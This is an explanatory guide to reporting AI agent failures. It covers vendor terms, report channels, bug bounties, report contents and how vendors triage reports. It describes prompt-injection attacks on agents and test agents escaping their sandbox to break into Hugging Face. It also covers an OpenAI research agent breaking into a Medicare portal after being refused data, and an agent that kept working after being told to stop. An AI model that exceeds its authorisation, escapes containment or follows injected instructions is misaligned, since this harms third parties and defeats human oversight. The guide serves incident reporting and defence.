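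His main remedy is a duty to maintain a way to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it. That makes sense, because cutting off one part of an agent can leave the rest running. He also wants emergency powers over the infrastructure that agents run on, and fallbacks for when a stop fails.

Even a good stop control works only if someone uses it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator. Passengers went by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The hazard was in plain view and nobody needed permission to act, whereas an agent's user may have to recognise a problem that looks like normal work.

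### What vendors' terms expect of the user

Google tells users of auto browse that they are responsible for Gemini's actions during a task, including mistakes and unexpected purchases. It calls monitoring the most important protection and says its own safeguards aren't meant to replace it.

Anthropic likewise holds Cowork users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including messages, purchases, changes to data, actions in their apps and scheduled tasks. Users must also follow other websites' terms, including any limits on automated visitors. That could be difficult when the agent chooses the sites, because the user may not know which terms apply until the agent has broken them.

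Anthropic tells users on the same page not to expect to check every command, and to look out for unexpected patterns instead. This is compatible with holding them responsible for the result, since a person can answer for a result without having checked every step. The two positions fit less well for scheduled tasks, which Anthropic acknowledges users can't monitor in real time. Its solution is to keep risky work out of scheduled tasks.

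Both statements come from help pages and describe only how the vendor sees its relationship with the user. Whether a restaurant may keep a deposit or a bank must refund a payment depends on the other contracts involved and on local law. Local law may also limit how much responsibility a company can pass to a consumer.

### Green's case against relying on human checks

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) gives a reason to doubt this arrangement, although he wrote about public agencies. Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight when governments use algorithms, for example to help decide who receives a benefit. He argues that the evidence suggests people can't do the checking these policies expect of them. He also argues that by assuming people can, the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms and let agencies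 and vendors avoid blame when something goes wrong.

The earlier studies of people supervising agents partly support the first step. But on the deceptive websites, supervisors usually looked when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, so Green's objection is stronger against constant monitoring than against a clear question before a payment.

The second step applies less directly here. A person denied a benefit didn't choose the algorithm, whereas the user of a booking agent chose it, benefits from it and usually knows what the right answer looks like. But the incentive is similar. If a vendor can count the user as a safeguard without showing that users catch errors, it has less reason to fix a confusing display or a slow stop button.

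Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. A vendor could similarly test how often ordinary users stop its agent before harm occurs, and publish the result. If few users succeed, the product needs more safeguards that don't depend on their attention.

### The case for keeping the user responsible

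The user decides what the agent is for, what it can access and which actions need approval. Often the user is also the only person who can tell that a result is wrong. For example, if a user types "Saturday" when booking a dinner that is on Friday, the vendor cannot know that the date is wrong. A user who expects to pay for such mistakes has good reason to check the date before approving the booking.

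Other people also need someone to be responsible for what the agent does. A restaurant can't easily find out whether a customer or their agent chose the day of a booking. If customers could cancel for free by blaming an agent, some would do so dishonestly, and restaurants might respond by blocking agents or asking everyone for larger deposits. Making the user pay the restaurant's cancellation fee avoids this, and the user could still claim the money back from the vendor if the product was at fault.

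This is a good argument for holding the user responsible for a booking first. It doesn't show that the user should ultimately bear every loss, because some failures are much easier for the vendor to prevent.

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The user typed the wrong day | The user |
| The agent chose the wrong day but showed it before booking | Either, since the user could have read it and the vendor could improve the agent |
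| Text hidden on a web page hijacked the agent | Mainly the vendor, unless the user had ignored a clear warning |
| The user pressed stop in time, but the harness carried on | The vendor |

If users are held responsible for the last two, they can do little differently next time except give the agent less access, and the vendor has less incentive to fix the fault. Neither Google's page nor Anthropic's makes an exception for these cases, so a user who pressed stop in time should keep evidence of when they did.

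## How to write a report and where to send it

Once the agent has stopped and the user has saved the record, the user can report the problem to the vendor, an employer, the owner of the website involved or an authority. Each can fix a different part of the problem. The vendor can change the agent, an employer can cut off the agent's access to company accounts, and the website's owner can remove hostile text from a page.

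### Choosing a channel

In-product feedback suits odd behaviour that did no harm, such as an agent comparing furniture when the user wanted to book a restaurant table. It takes a few seconds, but a rating leaves little room to explain, and the user may never hear back.

If the user suspects prompt injection, it's better to email the vendor's safety address or use a dedicated report button. An email can include screenshots and an account of what happened after the user stopped the agent. It should go out the same day if possible, because the malicious page may still be affecting other people's agents.

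A security or bounty programme is the right place to report a weakness that someone can reproduce, such as a web page that hijacks the agent almost every time. The reports go to people who repair security flaws, and some programmes pay for them. These programmes are a poor fit for something that happened once and that the user can't explain.

If the agent was using a work account, the first report should go to the employer's security team. They can suspend the account and check whether the same thing happened to colleagues, and the employer may have a legal duty to tell people whose data leaked. They can also protect colleagues quickly by having the site blocked. Anthropic lets administrators block sites for Claude in Chrome, and OpenAI accepts requests from business customers to block a site for ChatGPT's agent mode. An employee may not have the vendor's feedback buttons. According to Anthropic's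 *Managing user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* (as of March 2026), an organisation's owners can switch off thumbs ratings for their members.

The employee should still save screenshots, because the employer's logs may be incomplete. In June 2026, OpenAI's compliance logs included agent-mode conversations but not the agent's individual actions, so the security team could not see from them what the agent clicked.

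When other people are at risk, someone outside the vendor may need to know. If a restaurant's booking page contains hidden instructions, the restaurant can remove them today, but the vendor may need weeks to make its agent resist them. The user should find the restaurant's telephone number independently, not from the suspicious page. Larger websites often name a security contact in a public file called security.txt. Anthropic's, for instance, links to a report form on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes. The bank and the police handle theft or fraud, and a data protection authority can investigate leaks of personal data.

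A user can report through more than one of these channels, but the order matters. If a stranger has the user's card details, the user should call the bank before emailing the vendor.

### Routes for Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in Chrome

The table lists the ways to report a problem given in the vendors' help pages. The Claude in Chrome entry comes from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting*, and the Gemini entry comes from Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*.

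| Product | Odd behaviour | Suspected injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome (2 December 2026) | Thumbs down in the side panel | "Report suspected prompt injection" |
| Claude Cowork (27 October 2026) | In-app feedback button | The same button, or an email to Anthropic |
| ChatGPT agent mode (6 June 2026) | OpenAI Support | OpenAI Support |
| Gemini in Chrome (8 August 2026) | "Bad response" below the reply | "More", then "Settings & help", then "Send feedback" |

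Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (as of 26 November 2026) gives usersafety@anthropic.com as the address for reporting outputs that may be inaccurate, biased or harmful. In July 2026, Anthropic also listed this address for users to report safety issues. Technical faults and account problems with Claude in Chrome go to Anthropic's support team. A stop button that does nothing could be reported to either, but the safety address seems the better choice if the agent did harm after the user pressed the button.

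OpenAI's June guide to agent mode tells users to stop a suspicious task immediately, but the only general contact it gives is OpenAI Support. The user should therefore state the suspicion in the first line of the report, for example "possible prompt injection in agent mode", so that whoever sorts the messages doesn't mistake it for a billing question.

Google's feedback form for Gemini in Chrome has a box for a description and lets you attach a screenshot. A "Bad response" rating applies to one reply, so it is less useful when the reply was fine but Gemini did something wrong on a website. Google also offers "Report legal issue" under each response.

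People who have never used the agent can report it too. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* (as of 7 August 2026) includes forms for members of the public. But someone who receives a strange email from another person's agent usually has no session to cite and may not know which product sent it. They should tell the person whose agent sent the email, who can stop the agent and has the record of the session.

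Anthropic says on the same page that, after a warning, it may stop processing notices from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones. An occasional false alarm sent in good faith shouldn't be nearly enough to cause this.

### What the bounty programmes accept

OpenAI's programme has the clearest rules on agents of those covered here. OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that could cause real harm but aren't conventional security flaws. It accepts reports of attacker text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. Other potentially harmful actions by an agent also qualify if the harm is plausible and material. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules.

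The 50% rule measures how reliable an attack is, not how much harm it does. If 1,000 agents visit a booking page that hijacks one in ten, the attack would hijack 100 of them and still fall far short of the threshold. A user who has seen such an attack once should still report it through Support, but shouldn't expect a reward.

Anthropic's public programme is narrower. Under its rules of 7 May 2026, Anthropic pays for vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code, and excludes problems with what the model writes, including jailbreaks and hallucinations. It asks people to email those problems to modelbugbounty@anthropic.com with enough detail to replicate them. An older disclosure programme, which some guides may still link to, closed to new reports on 7 May 2026. A separate scheme, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, covers universal jailbreaks, which are techniques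 that defeat the safeguards whatever the question.

An agent that follows instructions from a hostile web page doesn't fit clearly into either scheme. A fault that lets Claude Code run a command without showing its permission prompt is closer to the public programme, since the fault is in the harness. But Anthropic warned in May that it was already working on a broader fix for such faults and would probably close many new reports as duplicates. If the user had chosen to accept edits automatically, Anthropic also doesn't count it as a vulnerability when Claude Code changes a file in the working folder and other software then runs that file.

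In practice, companies may apply the distinction between model and code less strictly. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that all three companies paid the researcher Aonan Guan for attacks on their coding tools. He planted instructions in places such as titles and comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the tools acted on them. Guan had worked out these attacks and demonstrated their results, which is much more than reporting that an agent did something strange.

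Google runs a reward programme for its AI products. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $20,000 for reporting attacks that change a victim's account or data in Google's flagship products, and up to $15,000 for reporting attacks that steal sensitive data. eWeek's *Google Offers $20K Bounty for Chrome AI Security Breach* gives the same maximum for Chrome's AI agent. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* lists a bug-tracker form and Google's Bug Hunters site as places to report security bugs in the browser itself. Someone who can't tell whether the fault is in Gemini or Chrome could reasonably start at Bug Hunters and mention both products.

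Other companies accept only reports that show harm to a user. The Browser Company, which makes the Arc and Dia browsers, requires the harm to be specific and demonstrable, and rejects injections that only lead to "unexpected behaviors". 0DIN, an independent programme run from Mozilla, covers Cursor, OpenAI's Atlas browser and Perplexity's Comet, among others. It offers $2,500 to $7,500 for making an app change data without authorisation, and $5,000 to $15,000 for making it run commands.

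Anthropic's bounty programme forbids attacks on other people's accounts. Researchers also may not disclose a vulnerability to anyone else until Anthropic gives written permission. A user who wants to warn the restaurant straight away should do so before entering the programme, or send an ordinary safety report instead.

### What to put in

Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate a safety issue. This is hard to provide for a web agent because the page may have changed by the next morning. The following details give the vendor a reasonable chance of finding the cause even if it can't repeat the event.

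| Detail | Why the vendor needs it |
|---|---|
| The task, in the user's exact words | It shows what the agent had permission to do |
| The first unexpected act | Later mistakes may only be consequences of it |
| Date, time and time zone | Staff can find the event in the logs |
| Product, version and model | An update may already have fixed the fault |
| Session or request identifier | It leads to the exact run |
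| Pages and apps that were open | One of them may contain hostile text |
| Approval mode | It shows which checks should have caught the action |
| How the user stopped the agent, and what happened next | It helps to separate an action in flight from a stop that failed |
| Harm done, including "none that I know of" | It tells staff how urgent the report is |

The agent's first unexpected act is easy to misidentify because people naturally begin with the moment they noticed something. If the agent asked for a passport number at 18:43 but had opened an unfamiliar page at 18:42, opening the page is the better starting point. The time zone matters because 18:43 in London is 10:43 in San Francisco.

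Users shouldn't try to re-create a suspected attack to strengthen the report. Anthropic's policy prohibits deliberately bypassing its safeguards without authorisation, including by prompt injection. A second attempt could also cause harm that the first one didn't. The report only needs to give the steps that led to the problem and the address of the page.

It also makes sense for the user to write the report without the agent's help. The agent's account of its own behaviour can be wrong, and Anthropic reserves the right to close AI-written bounty reports that are false or only theoretical. If the agent offered an explanation, the user can quote it and label it as the agent's.

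### Cursor's bug form

The bug form on Cursor's support forum has fields for most of these details. In *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, the user filled in the steps, the expected behaviour, the operating system, the full version number, the model and the "Request ID with privacy disabled".

The user's description was short. Staff replied with a detail the user hadn't mentioned, that the agent had begun searching for Python cache files after claiming to have stopped. They presumably found this by looking up the request, which would explain why they didn't ask any questions.

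The words "with privacy disabled" matter because staff can only use an identifier if it leads to something they can read. When a privacy setting keeps the conversation from the vendor, the identifier may show little more than that a request took place. A user with an ordinary fault, such as a stop button that doesn't work, can switch the setting off, repeat the problem in an empty test project, and send the identifier from that test. Switching it off for a project full of client files isn't worth the risk, and after a suspected attack nobody should repeat anything.

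The version details were also useful. The first user was on Windows, but a later post reported the same problem on Linux, so Windows alone wasn't the cause. The later post gave no steps or request identifier, though, which left much less to investigate. When asked which model they were using, the first user answered "Auto", a setting that lets Cursor choose, so only the logs could show which model had been running.

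### What a report discloses

When someone gives a reply a thumbs rating, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, including custom styles and preferences, according to *Is my data used for model training* (undated). The stored data excludes raw content from connectors such as Google Drive, unless someone copied that content into the conversation. Anthropic also keeps data sent with bug reports for five years.

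A conversation with a browser agent can include screenshots. Claude in Chrome, for example, takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and everything visible in them becomes part of the conversation. If Claude looked at the user's inbox before opening the restaurant's site, a rating about the restaurant could well include a screenshot of the inbox.

Before using feedback, Anthropic separates it from the user's ID, such as an email address. This gives some protection, but it doesn't remove names in screenshots. It probably also makes it harder for staff to reply with questions, which is another reason to email about anything serious.

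A limited number of authorised OpenAI staff and outside service providers can see agent-mode content, including screenshots. They may view it to investigate abuse or a security incident, answer a support request, handle legal matters, or, if the user hasn't opted out, improve the models. OpenAI logs this access. Deleting a chat also deletes its screenshots, and OpenAI removes both from its systems within 90 days, so it is better to wait until OpenAI has dealt with the report before deleting the chat.

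Google lets users choose whether to include a screenshot. If the page shows something private, a written description is often enough. A post on Cursor's forum needs the most care because anyone can read it.

Before sending anything, the user should make a copy of the evidence and remove these from the copy:

- passwords, one-time codes and card numbers
- passport and other identity numbers
- other people's names, addresses and messages
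- company information that the employer hasn't agreed to share

A label such as "[my phone number]" is better than a blank, because the reader can see what kind of information was at risk. The user should keep the suspicious text itself, the times, the identifiers and the web address. A web address can contain private details, such as a booking code, but attackers can also hide instructions in it, so it's safer to replace only the private part than to shorten the address.

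A thumbs rating sends the whole conversation, so the user can't make these edits. If the conversation contains something the user doesn't want to share, it is better to email two or three selected screenshots.

### The passport request, reported twice

Suppose a user asks Claude in Chrome to book a restaurant table, and it asks for a passport number. Everything in this example is invented, including the restaurant and the version number. A frightened user might write this:

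> Your AI is dangerous!! I was only booking dinner and it tried to steal my identity. I told it to stop and it just kept going. It has obviously been hacked. My passport number is [the user gives the full number], please check whether anyone has it now. This needs to be fixed TODAY.

The same user, half an hour later, could send this to Anthropic's safety address:

> **Subject:** Claude in Chrome asked for my passport number during a restaurant booking (possible prompt injection)
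>
> **Task as typed:** "Book a table for four at Bellwood Kitchen this Friday at 7 pm."
>
> **What happened (Tuesday 24 November 2026, London time):**
>
> 18:41: I sent the task. Claude opened the restaurant's site and chose Friday at 7 pm.
>
> 18:42: Claude opened a page called "Guest verification". This was the first thing I didn't expect.
>
> 18:43: Claude wrote in the chat that it needed my passport number to confirm the table. I didn't give it. I pressed the stop button and typed nothing. One more page began to load, and then Claude stopped. I saw no further activity by 18:50.
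>
> **Set-up:** I was using the side panel on the Pro plan, set to "Automatically approve", with extension version 1.9.4 in Chrome on Windows 11. I don't know which model it was. The conversation is in my history as "Table for four on Friday". My webmail was open in another tab.
>
> **Harm:** Claude typed my name and phone number into the booking form. I don't know whether it sent them. The restaurant has no booking for me, and I found no new emails or payments.
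>
> **What I checked:** I rang the restaurant. They say they never ask for passports and don't recognise the "Guest verification" page.
>
> **What I don't know:** I don't know whether the page contained an instruction to ask for my passport number or Claude misread the page. I haven't reopened the page or tried to repeat the task.
>
> **Attached:** Two screenshots with my phone number covered, and the full web addresses of both pages.

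The angry version contains one useful fact, that an agent asked for a passport number during a booking. Even that takes some guessing, because the user wrote about a stolen identity instead of a request. Staff can't tell which product it was, when it happened or which restaurant was involved. The user has also sent the passport number, which the agent never got, to a stranger's inbox.

"I told it to stop and it just kept going" could describe several situations. The model may have continued after the user typed "stop", or the harness may have failed to respond to the stop button. Or the button may have worked while one last page was still loading. The later report explains in three sentences that the user pressed the button, one page began to load, and nothing else happened. That looks much more like an action already in progress than a failed stop.

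The angry user is also certain that hacking was the cause, but an honest mistake could have produced the same request. With the second report, staff can open the conversation and see what the "Guest verification" page showed Claude. If the page contained an instruction aimed at AI agents, they can study the attack. If it was an ordinary form, Claude probably misread it, and the restaurant's staff may not have known about the form.

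The telephone call is useful in either case and also warns the restaurant. If the page is hostile, other diners may be seeing it too, with or without an agent. The restaurant needs the page's address, the time and a screenshot, but not the approval mode or the extension version.

A report this thorough might take 15 minutes, and many people won't spend that long reporting a problem with a restaurant booking. A shorter one is still worth sending: "At 18:43 London time on 24 November, Claude in Chrome asked for my passport number while booking a restaurant table. I pressed stop and it stopped. The conversation is called 'Table for four on Friday'."

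## What vendors do with user reports

Once a report arrives, the vendor's staff have to judge how urgent it is, find the run in their logs, work out what went wrong, fix it and reply. Vendors publish much more about how to send a report than about any of these steps.

### From the inbox to a fix

The clear version of the passport report from the last section would first go to someone who sorts messages, and that person should give a possible prompt injection high priority. Anthropic asks Cowork users to report suspicious behaviour immediately and says their reports improve its defences. On the page where it makes this request, it doesn't say how soon anyone will read a report or whether the sender will get an answer.

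Staff then look for the run. OpenAI keeps agent-mode chats, browsing history and screenshots until the user deletes them, so it can still find a run weeks later if the user has kept the chat. Anthropic, however, removes Cowork's temporary cloud environment when a session ends, so a program that Claude wrote and ran there may be gone even if the conversation survives. On Team and Enterprise plans, the employer can send a record of Cowork events to its own monitoring tools, and may then have details that the employee lacks.

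Reproducing the problem is harder because the agent doesn't behave the same way every time, even if the page hasn't changed. If a page hijacks an agent on 10% of visits and staff repeat the task 10 times, there is a 35% chance that nothing goes wrong (0.9 to the power of 10). After 30 attempts the chance is still about 4%. A vendor that can't reproduce a problem after a few tries has therefore learned little about whether the user was right.

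The fix depends on the cause. If the "Guest verification" page contained a hidden instruction, staff can train a classifier to recognise similar text. If Claude should have asked before typing the telephone number, they need to fix the permissions. If it misread an ordinary form, they probably need to change the model, which usually takes longer. Even a new classifier can take time. By Perez's dates, Fable 5 returned in full, with the classifier described earlier, 19 days after the US government's order. The company had reason to act quickly because a major product had been withdrawn, so an ordinary report may well take longer to resolve.

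| Step | What vendors document | What they promise or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Anthropic has a safety address and a button for suspected injection | How soon someone reads the report |
| Matching to logs | OpenAI allows authorised staff to open chats and screenshots for support or a security investigation | Whether they do this for every report |
| Reproduction | Cursor's staff ask for versions, identifiers and recordings in public threads | How often they try before giving up |
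| Fix | Anthropic publishes attack rates with older and newer safeguards | Which changes came from user reports |
| Answer | Cursor's staff reply on the forum | Whether someone who emails a safety report hears back |

### What Anthropic has published since its pilot

When Anthropic gave its Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, it argued that internal tests can't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice. It promised to use what it learned to refine its classifiers, train its models and develop better permission controls.

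Its defences have improved since then. In November 2025, Anthropic tested four models with no safeguards, with the old safeguards and with improved safeguards. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Model alone | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
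| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards let through roughly a fifth as many attacks as the old ones, whichever model they protected. This is encouraging for anyone who reports an injection, because it suggests a vendor can fix a good deal without waiting for a new model.

But these figures come from an automated attacker that Anthropic built, and professional testers supplied the attacks for the August 2026 test described earlier. Neither set of results shows how many attacks users found, or how many of their reports led to a change. Anthropic may have learned a lot from its users, and it could show this by publishing how many reports it received, how many it confirmed and how many led to a fix.

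### What users notice and monitors miss

An automatic monitor can check tasks that nobody is watching and text that no person would see. Before the 2025 pilot, Anthropic tested four kinds of attack specific to browsers, including the hidden form fields and tab titles mentioned earlier. These attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time before Anthropic added new protections and 0% afterwards. Users would probably not have reported them, because there was little to notice.

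Monitors are worse at catching mistakes that depend on something only the user knows. If a user asks for "the usual place" and the agent books the wrong branch of a restaurant, every click can look sensible. The user finds out from the confirmation email or on arrival. People who never used the agent also notice problems. For example, a supplier might get an odd message about bank details.

Reports come from an unrepresentative group of users. To send one, a user has to notice the problem, blame the agent rather than themselves, find the right button and think reporting is worth the time. Users are therefore more likely to report obvious or expensive failures than subtle ones. Someone whose agent passed their address to a stranger may never know there was anything to report. News coverage can also prompt people to report oddities they would otherwise have ignored.

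### More reports with fewer failures

The number of reports depends on how many tasks people run, how often the agent fails and what share of the failures people report. In this invented example, the vendor improves its agent in April and also adds a more prominent report button.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 900 |
| Share of failures that users report | 2% | 8% |
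| Reports | 20 | 72 |

Reports rise to 3.6 times the March figure, while failures fall by 10%. Because people also run more tasks, the failure rate falls by 40%, from 0.1% to 0.06%. Conversely, if the vendor hid the button, reports would fall even if the agent got worse.

The vendor knows the number of tasks and the number of reports, but not the two rows in between. It could check a random sample of tasks, but failures are so rare that the sample has to be large. Among 10,000 tasks from each month, it would expect about 10 failures in March and 6 in April, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 from each month, it would expect 100 and 60, which would be much more convincing. Nobody can review that many tasks by hand, so a monitor has to review most of them, and it will miss some failures.

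Comparing user reports with a monitor's results gives another estimate of the total number of failures. Suppose a monitor correctly identifies 450 failures in April, and 36 of the 72 user reports concern runs on its list. The monitor caught half of the failures that users reported. If it also caught half of the failures they didn't report, there were 900 in total. This assumption is doubtful, because users and monitors tend to detect different failures. If the monitor is worse at catching the failures users report than at catching the rest, the estimate will be too high.

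Outsiders usually can't do either calculation, because they don't know how many tasks there were. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving misaligned agents. That count isn't a failure rate, and it will probably grow as the company searches further. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day on having its models help search about 50 petabytes of data for such incidents.

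### How Hugging Face's intruder was traced

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. The agents escaped their isolated environment through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. This timeline combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

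| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. Staff link the activity to the test, and on-call responders advise that it needn't stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of Artifactory, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
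| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and stopped an AI-driven intrusion, but doesn't know which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company again |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

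Two details confirmed the match on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. According to the later technical report, the alert on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and nothing connected it to the break-in at Hugging Face at the time. The first account could therefore give the impression that OpenAI had noticed that break-in when it had not. Without the alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to trace the Hugging Face attack.

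Hugging Face detected an intrusion through AI-assisted monitoring, then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It says this took hours instead of days. The intruders had moved through its systems over a weekend, so slow weekend cover may have been part of the problem. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

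Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it, so a report form at OpenAI would not have been enough. It needed somewhere to send technical traces, such as server names, so that AI companies could check whether any belonged to them. This would have helped only if Hugging Face had found OpenAI's server name early enough, and it is unclear when it did.

If the companies had compared their evidence on 17 July, OpenAI could have stopped the test two days earlier. That might have prevented agents from reading 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own store on 19 July, but it would have been too late to prevent the damage at Hugging Face.

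OpenAI missed a better opportunity in June, when stopping the test after the alert on the 27th might have prevented the intrusion two weeks later. Someone investigated the alert, but a week later the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't appreciate that the agents were coordinating through a message board. In its August report, OpenAI promised rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can order a pause. The confusion over the September run described earlier suggests that these rules weren't yet working reliably.

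When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own computers instead, and passed the feedback to the providers, which it didn't name. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme through which security teams can apply for access to its models' cyber capabilities. Whether or not the feedback prompted this, it solves the problem for only one customer, and another company could face the same refusals during an attack.

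### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, the vendor knew about a breach that the affected agency hadn't noticed. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After the agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal that Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said in New York (*Press conference*, 2026) that the agent had accessed public and non-public files, but that nobody believed it had accessed personal information.

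Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages tabled in parliament and set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time (UTC+10), so the breach happened on 18 June in UTC.

| Date (AEST) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of past runs |
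| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email during a daily check |
| 14 September | They begin to test whether the vulnerability is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national security bodies learn of it |
| 24 September | Albanese makes it public |

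The incident went unrecorded for almost eight weeks, and at least four more weeks passed before OpenAI told the agency. The email then sat in the inbox for another day and a half. Albanese complained that OpenAI had written to "just the public mailbox", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). Promptly emailing the same mailbox in August would have saved far more time than using a better address.

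Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more before informing people. That is a weak reason to wait when a flaw may still be open on a live government server, because someone with worse intentions could find it. Kwon accepted this and said it was better to inform people even with partial information. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates. The company is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

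The wording of OpenAI's email may also have slowed the response. The email explained that a model had read internal files, but it presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia handled it much like any other tip. Staff tested the flaw before they alerted the rest of government. A subject line such as "Our AI agent accessed your server on 18 June" would have been harder to treat as routine. Government services minister Katy Gallagher said officials didn't clearly understand what the agent had done until a technical briefing. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* places that briefing two days before the public announcement.

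A channel for outsiders to report to OpenAI wouldn't have helped much here, because Services Australia had nothing to report. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. The agency needed OpenAI to have a current list of security contacts, a short deadline for contacting them and someone responsible for checking that a person had replied.

### Who has a duty to report

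OpenAI has said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment during training, testing and use, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Some laws require companies to report serious incidents, but these laws cover few of the problems an ordinary user would meet.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
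| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use a high-risk system | Monitor it, and tell the provider immediately about a serious incident, then the authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, including data from customers |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and major disruption |
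| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

The three EU articles concern high-risk systems, so companies will mostly have to follow them from the postponed dates given earlier (December 2027 or August 2028). They probably won't cover consumer booking agents. Article 55 of the Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

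California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. These generally involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An unwanted request for a passport number falls far below that threshold.

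The Medicare breach probably wouldn't have met the reporting threshold either, since there is no evidence that it injured anyone. If a 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. Even then, a report to a regulator in Brussels or California may not reach the organisation whose server is vulnerable. Australia is considering its own mandatory reporting scheme for AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. The scheme would have to require notice to the victim as well as to the government.

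Article 73 already addresses Kwon's stated reason for the delay by letting a provider send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

### What researchers propose

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI lags far behind that for software security. It proposes a standard report form, which would make it easier for vendors to sort and reproduce problems. It also calls for companies to run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. Most of the bounty programmes in the last section are narrower than this.

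Their third proposal is shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone the problem may affect. A hidden instruction that works on one company's agent may work on others, but a user must currently report it to each vendor separately. A shared service could also have given Hugging Face somewhere to send its evidence before it knew who was responsible. The service would need strict access rules, because a collection of attacks that still work would be very useful to an attacker.

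*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) focuses on what investigators need once a report arrives. It groups the possible causes into the system itself, the circumstances in which it ran (such as a prompt injection), and errors in how the agent understood its task. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used. Public accounts of incidents rarely include this material, partly because it can be private.

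They therefore recommend that companies keep these records and make them available to investigators on request. Current products don't always make this easy. OpenAI's June 2026 compliance logs, for example, are missing agent actions.
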